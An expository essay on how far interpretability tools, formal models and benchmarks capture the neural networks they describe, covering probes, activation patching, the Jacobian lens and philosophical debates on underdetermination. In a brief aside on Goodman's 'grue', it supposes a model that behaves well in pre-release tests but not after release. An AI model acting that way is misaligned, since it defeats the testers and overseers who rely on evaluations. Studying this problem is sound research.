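# Whether formal models and interpretability tools capture the AI systems they describe

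## What it means to describe a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Neural networks run chat assistants, image classifiers and game-playing programs. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training finds the numbers that make it work. Because nobody writes the network's behaviour by hand, researchers have to study the finished network to learn how it does its job. They have produced many kinds of description, including diagrams of internal parts, labels for internal states, mathematical models of goals and test scores. A description can be clear, exact and well made without capturing the network.

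### Weights, activations and a puzzle

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. The network does its arithmetic in layers, each passing its result to the next. In the simplest kind of network, a layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a grid of weights, *b* is a list of further adjustable numbers, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

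A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets laypeople inspect such models, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A language model then computes an activation for every token at every layer, converts the last token's final-layer activation into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text and runs again. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how the weights are set. Researchers start with random values and have the model predict the next word of a text trillions of times. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Large models have billions or trillions of weights.

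Researchers can read out every one of these numbers, compute the output for any input, and change any internal value as precisely as they like, but they mostly cannot explain how the network does what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the strange paradox of mechanistic interpretability, which is the attempt to work out the computations inside trained networks. They compare researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will, but still has most of science left to do.

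*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that practitioners understand the code defining a network that learns to recognise objects, which can be fewer than 100 lines, but understand the trained network less well because it is hard to compress. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for judging a position in Go. A network that recognises everyday objects must store many facts that follow from no principle, for example that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to carry them. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that researchers do better to study how a network learns than what it has learned, though they left open the possibility that someone might find a useful intermediate language. Their argument is strong against any short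 description of everything a capable network does, but weaker against a short description of one particular behaviour, which is what most interpretability research looks for.

By late 2026 AI systems had begun to read weights directly. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on small game-playing networks. Astra had written the weights of one network for Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, and only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two AI models translated those weights back into ordinary code without running the network, and the code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. Networks that had learned their games through training were harder to interpret. Shown only the weights of a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named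 the game in three runs out of three, but it mistakenly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player has to stand still to whack. On two less familiar games it again recovered the layout but missed most of the rules. The comparison is uneven, since the models that did the translating could use Python and Astra had no tools for the trained networks, and the whole study took three days. Still, it suggests that a full list of weights can be quite readable when someone designed the network as a program, and that trained weights are seldom as tidy. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reported a similar split. The model under study was good at local statistics of the weights, but when it had to say what they meant, it fell back on models and datasets it already knew.

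### The target and the description

The target is the system that someone wants to know about. It may be a single trained network or a whole product, which includes the network and the instructions, filters and tools around it. A description is anything offered as an account of the target.

The Polish-American engineer Alfred Korzybski gave this distinction its best-known form in 1931, when he remarked that a map is not the territory. He added, in a less quoted remark, that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had named the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", the error of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. His main example was the physicist's particle of matter with an exact position at an exact instant. He thought this concept was excellent for calculation,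 but that people were mistaken when they took it for what nature consists of. Someone who labels a pattern of activations "deception", and then talks about the network's deception part as they might talk about its power supply, risks the same error.

The distinction between map and territory is unusual for neural networks because the network is itself a mathematical object. Its weights, together with the rules for using them, describe it completely. Yet this description explains very little, which shows that people want more from a description than completeness.

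A description of a neural network may have to do any of four separate jobs: predict the network's outputs, predict the effect of interventions (how the output changes when somebody changes an internal value), name the algorithm (the steps by which the network gets from input to output), or give a person understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr that bears on the third job. Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers know nearly everything about the implementation of neural networks, but they do not know the algorithm.

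Understanding is the hardest of the four to define. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Lillicrap and Kording also ask for compactness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compactness alone is not enough, since a zip file is compact but doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

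### How the four jobs come apart

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the company Anthropic, correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network instead uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum as "near 92", and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the two paths yield 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had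 written, but learned to do arithmetic separately.

The schoolbook account is the easiest to understand, and it predicts the output perfectly wherever the model adds correctly. The two-path account agrees with it on every correct sum, but the two differ about what happens inside the network, so they predict different results when a researcher changes an internal signal. Suppose that during 36 + 59 a researcher replaces the signal for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the signal for "ends in 1 plus ends in 1". If the network carried digits, the ones column would now give 2 with nothing to carry, the tens column would give 8, and the answer would be 82. On the two-path account, the estimate would still be "near 92" and the last digit would now be 2, so the answer would be 92.

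Lindsey and colleagues carried out such a swap in a prompt that required the model to work out the year of a journal volume. They replaced the "6 plus 9" signal with "9 plus 9", and the model's prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses a separate step for last digits. It does not by itself rule out carrying, because 9 plus 9 also leaves a 1 to carry, so the schoolbook method would give 1998 too. The case for the two-path account depends on the other signals the researchers found, especially the one for the sum's approximate size. They traced these signals through a more readable network built to imitate the original, and they treat such findings as hypotheses to check by intervening on the original.

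With the full list of weights, anyone with a computer can calculate the model's exact output for any sum, and the exact result of any swap, without learning how the model adds. The two-path account describes an algorithm that a person can follow, but it gives no way to tell which sums the model will get wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a description behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's, layer by layer.

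### The main kinds of description

- A probe is a small classifier that reads some chosen property, such as whether a sentence is true, off the network's activations.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. They usually draw it as a diagram of parts and connections.
- A learned feature dictionary breaks each activation into a few active items from a very long list. A second network, most often a sparse autoencoder, learns the list, and people or language models then label the items.
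- A readout in words turns an activation into text. One simple version, the logit lens, applies the network's final conversion step to an earlier layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the activation at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gave "France" as its top token and "Paris" as its third. Other versions have a language model write out what an activation contains.
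- A formal model of goals treats the system as an agent that chooses actions so as to maximise some quantity, its utility, and derives what such an agent would do.
- A proof derives from stated assumptions that a system, or a mathematical stand-in for it, has some property in every case the assumptions cover.
- A benchmark score reduces the results of a fixed set of tests to one number, which people then read as a measure of the ability or trait in the benchmark's name.

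Sharkey and colleagues urge researchers to treat a new description of a network's parts as a hypothesis until tests support it, and complain that the field has often mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions. Most of these tests use a few basic techniques.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network registers that a sentence is in the past tense. She labels a few thousand sentences "past" or "not past", runs them through the network, and records the activation *h* at some layer. Then she trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from these activations alone, without changing the network. The probe is usually linear. It computes *w*·*h* + *b* and outputs "past" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit the labels, and the researcher tests the probe on sentences not used in training. If it does well, *w* marks a direction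 in activation space that correlates with past tense.

A probe's success shows only that a concept correlates with the network's activations. Sharkey and colleagues explain that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so the network may not use the information the probe finds. Because activations are very long lists of numbers, a probe can also pick up accidental regularities in the examples, and it can find only concepts that someone thought to label in advance.

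### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers study what information a network uses by changing its activations and observing the effect on its output. The bluntest such intervention is ablation, which replaces an activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses a list of zeros, while mean ablation uses the activation's average over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for the network. Both methods remove everything the activation carries at once. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the facts that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark and that it states a location, and damaging any of these may make the answer wrong.

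Activation patching is more selective. It takes two similar prompts and three runs.

1. Run the network on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a destination prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and note that it predicts "Rome".
3. Run the destination prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer, and see how the prediction changes.

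When Lincroft and colleagues moved the activation at "Tower" across in this way, the model predicted "Paris" instead of "Rome". Researchers normally repeat the swap at every layer and position to find where it has an effect.

A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, which locates the components that handle language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark. Neither patch would identify a component that only registers that the answer should be a place, and neither result can be assumed to hold for other kinds of prompts.

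The direction in which activations are copied between runs can also affect the result. A prompt is clean if it produces the behaviour under study and corrupted if it does not. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If component C needs both A and B, restoring only one of them does nothing because the other is still corrupted, so the sufficiency test misses both, while the necessity test finds them. If C needs only one of A and B, the sufficiency test finds both, but corrupting either one does no harm while the other is intact. A researcher who ran only the necessity test would then conclude that neither matters.

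Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in real networks that do little until another component fails, then take over part of its work. In one measurement, they made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. Ablating a component can therefore make it look much less important than it is when the network runs normally. Quanta Magazine also reports that researchers with strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one location have sometimes been able to change what the model knows by editing a different location.

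## Why formal descriptions can create a false sense of understanding

People can feel that they understand a network without being able to predict what it will do. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as the ability to predict how a thing will behave, change it with the expected result, and answer questions about what would have happened if some part had been different. The sense of understanding is a feeling of having grasped something, which can occur without that ability. The schoolbook account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers gives this feeling to almost anyone who went to school, but a person who relied on it would probably mispredict what happens when a researcher swaps one of the model's internal signals.

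Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, thinks the feeling of understanding is useful because it signals when to stop looking for more information. Someone with a false sense of understanding will therefore probably stop checking too soon.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Keil and Leonid Rozenblit measured how much people overestimate their understanding of everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil taught people to rate their understanding of a mechanism on a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,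 and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, an effect Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than they overrated their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

Warning people that they would have to explain the items made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage from the study quoted in Skeptophilia's blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015). Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total, reported in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*.

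The reason the ratings fall is less clear. The usual account is that people notice gaps in what they know about zippers when they try to explain one. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that people who had tried to explain a zipper also rated their understanding of how snow forms lower. Part of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence, in which case the size of the drop would be a poor measure of how many particular gaps a person had.

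One cause Keil proposed for this false sense of understanding is that people who learn what a part is for tend to feel that they also know how it works. A driver who knows that the brakes slow the car may not notice that they don't know how the brake lines and pads work. Similarly, someone who learns that a component of a neural network "detects landmarks" may not notice that they don't know how it does so.

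Rozenblit and Keil tested non-scientists on objects such as zippers, not on formal models. Ylikoski acknowledges that extending the illusion to science is a hypothesis, but he gives some reasons for it. Participants in the experiments could compare their explanations with an expert's, while scientists at the edge of their field have no expert explanation to check theirs against. Scientists also work hard to master the mathematics of a theory, and may then mistake understanding the theory for understanding the phenomenon. People show that they understand a theory by drawing the right inferences from it, which they can do even when the theory is false.

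### From a rigorous description to a confident claim

Ylikoski's point about theories can be extended into an argument that formal descriptions make people overconfident.

1. Formality signals rigour. Equations, proofs and exact definitions take skill to produce, so readers treat them as a sign of careful work.
2. Readers credit this rigour to the target. The mathematics may be flawless, but it establishes only what follows from the description's own assumptions.
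3. Nobody checks the step from the description to the target, because the description already feels like an explanation.

If all three premises hold, readers end up more confident about the target than the evidence justifies. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) makes a similar argument about science as a whole, claiming that mathematical models magnify illusions of understanding because a model that predicts well looks like an account of causes. One of its examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was most probable but gave an explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a critical reply, objects that this shows only that a correct calculation can accompany a faulty verbal explanation. This is a fair objection to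 relying heavily on one anecdote, and the argument needs evidence about how people in general respond to formal descriptions.

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested something close to the first premise. In the study, 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees, recruited through an online labour market, rated the quality of the research described in two real abstracts. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a prison record affects job seekers. For each person, one of the two abstracts ended with an added sentence that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. Adding it raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the increase varied a lot with the reader's field.

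| Field of degree | People | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

Eriksson did not test a version in which the extra sentence mentioned a model without giving an equation, so some of the gain may have come from the suggestion that the researchers had done more work. Most readers of interpretability papers probably resemble the group that the equation failed to impress, but the mathematics they read is seldom meaningless. It is usually correct, and the difficulty is telling whether it describes the network.

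In *STL*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check formal specifications, which are statements in logical notation of what a system must and must not do. Some participants knew the notation, signal temporal logic, in which one can write, for example, that a quantity *z* must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Participants saw a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether all plans that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases picked at random from 60 and rated their confidence in each answer.

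On average, participants judged 45 percent of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have found one winning plan and stopped looking. People preferred the formulas translated into English, but the translation made no detectable difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

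Thirteen of the participants were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated with somewhat higher scores (0.28), but this group's confidence was high and about the same whether its answers were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

The study had only thirteen participants, and specialists in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. It also tested whether people could work out what a description implies, not whether they attribute the description's rigour to the system it describes. Still, it shows that people trained in a formalism can be confident yet unable to tell their correct answers from their mistakes. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers, published between 2012 and 2022, that claimed people could interpret such specifications. None of the papers had tested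 the claim on anyone but its own authors.

Interpretability tools can also give data scientists a false sense of understanding. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using tools that chart how each input affects a model's prediction, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The models were far simpler than today's language models, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but more complicated tools seem unlikely to reduce the problem.

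### What formalising exposes

Several researchers have replied to Shiffrin and colleagues that vagueness is the greater danger. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that writing a theory as equations exposes unstated assumptions and shows when a supposed prediction does not follow from the theory. The equations also yield predictions precise enough to be shown wrong. Because every explanation is incomplete in some way, Heck would use the word "illusion" only for scientists who ignore contrary evidence or do not know the limits of their explanations. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, reject the idea that modellers settle for a good enough fit. They point to decades-long debates over small mismatches between model and data, such as the one about the exact mathematical form of the law relating practice to performance.

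The model that adds 36 and 59 supports this reply. The two-path account specified a separate signal for the last digits, so researchers could swap that signal and see whether the answer changed as expected. They could not have run this test if they had said only that the model has a feel for numbers, because that description doesn't identify a signal to swap.

The reply is strongest against the third premise of the overconfidence argument. A formal description lets people check the step from the description to its target, and sometimes prompts them to. But someone still has to check it, and the 25 papers on formal specifications suggest that a whole field can put this off for years. Heck regards a good fit as necessary but not sufficient, and wants researchers to test models under new conditions and write down their predictions before they see the data.

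Ylikoski recommends rewriting explanations as deductive arguments because doing so forces people to state their background assumptions and exactly what they want to explain. But he warns that this method does not catch filler terms, which are words used in place of a mechanism. For example, an argument can be valid even if one of its premises uses the word "understands" without describing the mechanism involved.

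### Wishful mnemonics and the renaming test

*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, describes a common source of filler terms. Researchers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. The names did not affect how the program ran, but people who read the code, including its author, could easily come to believe that the program understood things. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He suggested giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) notes that the phrase returned in 2025 and 2026 as a criticism of how people talk about the text that reasoning models write before they answer. Benchmark names are open to the same criticism.

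To apply the renaming test to a description of a neural network, one writes down what the researchers measured, replaces every suggestive name with a meaningless symbol, and checks which conclusions still follow. A conclusion that no longer follows depended on the name and needs its own evidence.

The test cannot show that a name is wrong. Names are also useful because they are easier to remember than symbols, and a good one helps researchers think of further experiments. A name can also turn out to be accurate, if enough of what people mean by the word is true of the component.

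### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a new way of reading a language model's activations, and the result soon acquired suggestive names. Some appeared in headlines, such as Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) and The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. Anthropic's post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opened by distinguishing thoughts that people can consciously access from processing they are unaware of. A commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026) called the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gave them a testable version of the hypothesis that consciousness depends on a "global workspace" through which specialised parts of the brain share information.

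The measurement behind these names is a refinement of the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers because they represent things differently from the final one. Anthropic's paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the correction. For an activation *h* at a chosen layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the final-layer activation *h*′, at the same token and at later ones. This produces a grid of numbers known as a Jacobian matrix. They average these grids over many token positions and 1,000 prompts:

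*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual final step, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average across contexts, push the model towards saying, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. In a text about the Napoleonic Wars, "enemy" may lead to "France", as the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, but that link should mostly disappear over a thousand varied prompts.

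Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in activation space. The researchers use the term J-space for everything one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10 percent of its variance across inputs. The researchers also extracted the model's representations of particular concepts and found that a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance lay in J-space.

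That small share had a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of the chosen item for that of another. When they swapped only the J-space parts, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping only the remainder, scaled to the same strength, had this result in 5 percent of trials, and in none once they also prevented the concept from re-entering J-space at later layers.

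The method itself produces part of the large gap between 59 and 5 percent. The researchers chose the directions for their average effect on the model's words, so those directions should affect its words more than the remainder does. *Verbalizable Representations* acknowledges that some relationship of this kind follows from how the directions are defined. The results on silent tasks are better evidence, since the definition does not guarantee them. When researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and "orange" ranked first in the readout at several layers. When they suppressed J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Astral Codex Ten recounts another experiment, in which the model had to name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. "France" appeared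 in the readout, though it was in neither the question nor the answer, and when researchers replaced it with "China", the model named China's currency.

If J-space were called G0035, it would still hold a small share of the variance, changing it would still change what the model reports, and the model would still need it for some kinds of reasoning. But these findings would not justify calling it an "inner monologue". A monologue has sentences and an order, whereas the lens produces a ranked list of separate tokens for one position at one layer. Because the researchers built the lens from the model's vocabulary, it would return tokens even for an activation with no verbal content. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lists are mostly noise. Other methods turn activations into full sentences, which look more like a monologue but may be partly invented.

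"Access consciousness" fits the experiments better, because the philosophers who use the term define it by function. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it in reasoning and in the direct control of speech and action, and the experiments tested several of these functions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduced a small example on an open model, accepts the resemblance but considers it premature to call the model's route to explicit report "conscious". *Verbalizable Representations* takes no position on whether the model experiences anything. It also lists differences between J-space and the workspace that neuroscientists describe. For example, the neuroscientists' workspace depends on signals looping between brain regions, while information in J-space is shared within a single pass through the network. Axios also noted that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything.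 None of the experiments tested for feeling, so a reader who concludes that Claude does feel something is relying on the word "consciousness" rather than on the results.

The 10 percent figure matters to anyone using the lens to audit a model for hidden intentions. The swaps showed that a small share of the variance can have a large influence, but the remaining 90 percent or more also contributes to the model's computation. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it supplied "unacceptable", and "adjective" never appeared among the top readouts. When they asked what part of speech should come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model had used the grammatical information both times, but the lens detected it only when the model had to name it.

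## The claim that every description selects among many

The Jacobian lens missed the grammatical information because its designers chose to describe activations by the words they make the model more likely to produce. A probe trained on parts of speech might have found that information, but it would have missed most of what the lens picks up. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude from such cases that any description of a system is selected from many equally accurate ones.

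### The argument and its two conclusions

The argument has three premises.

1. Anyone who describes a system has to fix which variables to mention, how much detail to give, what range of behaviour to cover and how much error to tolerate.
2. The system alone does not dictate these choices.
3. Other choices would give other accurate descriptions of the same system.

The two-path account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 involves all four choices. Its variables are the rough size of the sum and the last digit, and it describes the model in far less detail than an account of single weights would. It covers short additions and allows some imprecision, such as "near 92" for the size of the sum.

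It follows easily from the premises that every description is partial and suits some purposes better than others. Hardly anyone disputes this weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that no accurate description has a better claim than any other to be the account of what the system does. If that were true, people arguing about whether a network really plans ahead would differ only in which description they prefer.

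The strong conclusion needs a fourth premise, that nothing else makes one accurate description better than another. One might be better because it is simpler, or because it better predicts what happens when somebody changes the system. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this missing premise.

It also matters whether the descriptions contradict each other. A street map and a contour map of the same town are different, but both can be right. The two-path account and the schoolbook account of addition predict different answers after the same internal swap, so at most one of them is right about the result.

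### A chess program, a spring and an emerald

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, imagined a chess program running inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Anyone who applies the rule cell by cell can predict the grid's whole future without error, but a configuration that works as a general-purpose computer might need about 10 trillion cells. An observer who recognises it as a computer can follow its program instead, and one who recognises a chess player can look for White's best move.

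The same three descriptions apply to a chess program on a laptop, which can be treated as electronics, as an algorithm or as a player. They usually lead to the same predictions, because the electronics carry out the algorithm and the algorithm usually picks sensible moves. But if the program has a bug in its endgame, someone who treats it as a player will expect a good move, while someone who traces the electronics will correctly expect a blunder. Dennett holds that the lower-level prediction should be trusted in such cases, but that it usually takes too much computation to be practical. Treating the program as a player is therefore a shortcut with a known kind of error, and people can use it without denying that the electronics are there.

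Physicists have two standard ways to describe a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. The Lagrangian version uses the position *x* and velocity *v*:

*L* = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*², with the rule d/d*t*(∂*L*/∂*v*) = ∂*L*/∂*x*

The rule gives *ma* = −*kx*, where *a* is the acceleration. The Hamiltonian version replaces velocity with momentum, *p* = *mv*:

*H* = *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*², with the rules d*x*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*x*

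These rules give d*x*/d*t* = *p*/*m* and d*p*/d*t* = −*kx*, which combine into *ma* = −*kx* again. The formula *H* = *pv* − *L* converts one version into the other. The two versions use different variables but always predict the same motion for the weight. Some philosophers of physics still argue over which version better represents the structure of the world. Jill North has defended the Hamiltonian version and Erik Curiel the Lagrangian one, and no measurement of the spring could settle the dispute.

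The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a harder case. In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman (1978) applies it to anything green that is examined before a given date, and to anything blue that is not. If the date is 1 January 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" disagree about any emerald not examined before 2030. The two claims are real rivals, and somebody who digs up a new emerald in 2030 can find out which one fails.

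Goodman argued in his earlier work that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date. If people grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then, they would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". Our word would seem contrived to them. Which hypothesis looks simpler therefore depends partly on the vocabulary one starts with. Safety testers face a version of this problem, since every test passed before release fits both "the model behaves well" and "the model behaves well until release".

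### Underdetermination and worldmaking

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two theories of the world could fit every possible observation and still differ. One of his examples came from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In the first theory, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size as they move. In the second, space is a finite sphere, and everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre. A traveller would shrink and so would their ruler, so they could not tell by measuring which theory was true.

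When two theories fit the same observations but contradict each other, Quine argued, the contradiction must depend on a term whose meaning observation does not settle. He adopted Donald Davidson's suggestion of spelling the term differently in each theory, which removes the contradiction. He was still unsure whether to call both theories true or only his own, and he changed his mind over the years before deciding that the question was largely about words. He never doubted that the rival theories describe the same world.

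Others have been less cautious. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* describes sociologists who concluded that the world does little to constrain our beliefs, and literary theorists who concluded that texts have no determinate meaning. His main objection is that several theories can be logically compatible with the evidence without being equally well supported by it. For example, hardly anyone thinks the evidence from the emeralds supports "grue" as well as "green", although philosophers still disagree about why.

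Quine's doctrine does not apply neatly to neural networks. He was prepared to believe that reality exceeds what people can observe, but researchers can read every weight in a network. If two accounts of a network's algorithm passed every possible test, no unseen part of the network could show which was correct. This would be closer to what Quine called the indeterminacy of translation. He thought that two manuals for translating a language could conflict yet both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that there was nothing further for either manual to be right or wrong about. Actual interpretability studies are far from that situation because they run only a small share of the possible tests.

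Goodman went further than Quine. He argued that the sun always moves under one frame of reference and never moves under another, and that nothing can be said about how things are apart from every frame. He saw the same variety on a larger scale in the sciences and arts. No rules exist for converting biology into physics, let alone Van Gogh's vision into Canaletto's, and reductions of one system to another are rare and seldom unique. He preferred to speak of many worlds rather than many versions of one world.

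Even so, Goodman called his position "a radical relativism under rigorous restraints" and accepted, in *Notes on the Well-Made World* (1984), that not all descriptions are right. His examples also support less than his talk of many worlds suggests. He admitted that the sun is a pallid example, since astronomers routinely convert one frame into another, much as physicists convert *L* into *H*. Paintings are not literally true or false, so those of Van Gogh and Canaletto cannot contradict each other. Neither example gives two true descriptions that still conflict when stated in full.

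### Perspectives, idealisations and real patterns

Ronald Giere, in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), compared scientific theories to colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor and many mammals have two, so they see the same meadow differently. Neither group sees the one correct set of colours, though both can still make mistakes. Giere concluded that scientific claims are always qualified, roughly as "according to this theory or instrument, the world is like this". Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) discusses models that seem to conflict. Physicists have modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, whose particles interact strongly with their neighbours, and as a set of shells, in which each particle moves almost independently. Massimi treats such models as ways of exploring what is possible for a nucleus, so physicists can use both without believing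 that it is literally both a drop and a set of shells.

Angela Potochnik added in *Idealization and the Aim of Science* (2017) that scientists deliberately put falsehoods into their models, often with no plan to remove them, because the falsehoods help people grasp the causal pattern they care about. A circuit diagram of a network is usually an idealisation of this kind, because it leaves out components with small effects as if they had none. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know the main route by which the network recalls a fact. It would be a bad idealisation for someone who wants to know whether a rare prompt can trigger harmful behaviour, since an omitted component may be responsible.

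None of this explains what separates a good selection from an invented one. Dennett proposed a test based on compression. Listing the dots in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots with a few exceptions, a shorter message can give the rule and the exceptions. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

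Two different patterns can pass the test on the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple rule and treats its many failures as noise, while Brown finds some order in that noise and uses a more complicated rule that fails less often. Both make money betting on the next dot. Dennett then imagines them interpreting a person, Ella, and crediting her with somewhat different beliefs. When they bet on the choices they disagree about, neither does better in the long run. Dennett concludes that there need not be a deeper fact that settles which of them has listed her real beliefs.

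The example is less relativist than it looks, because Ella orders either the steak or the lobster, so each bet has a winner. The question of which scheme is correct as a whole may have no answer, but only while Brown and Jones ignore what goes on inside her head. Dennett grants that lower-level details could have settled a particular bet in advance, and researchers who study a neural network have access to such details.

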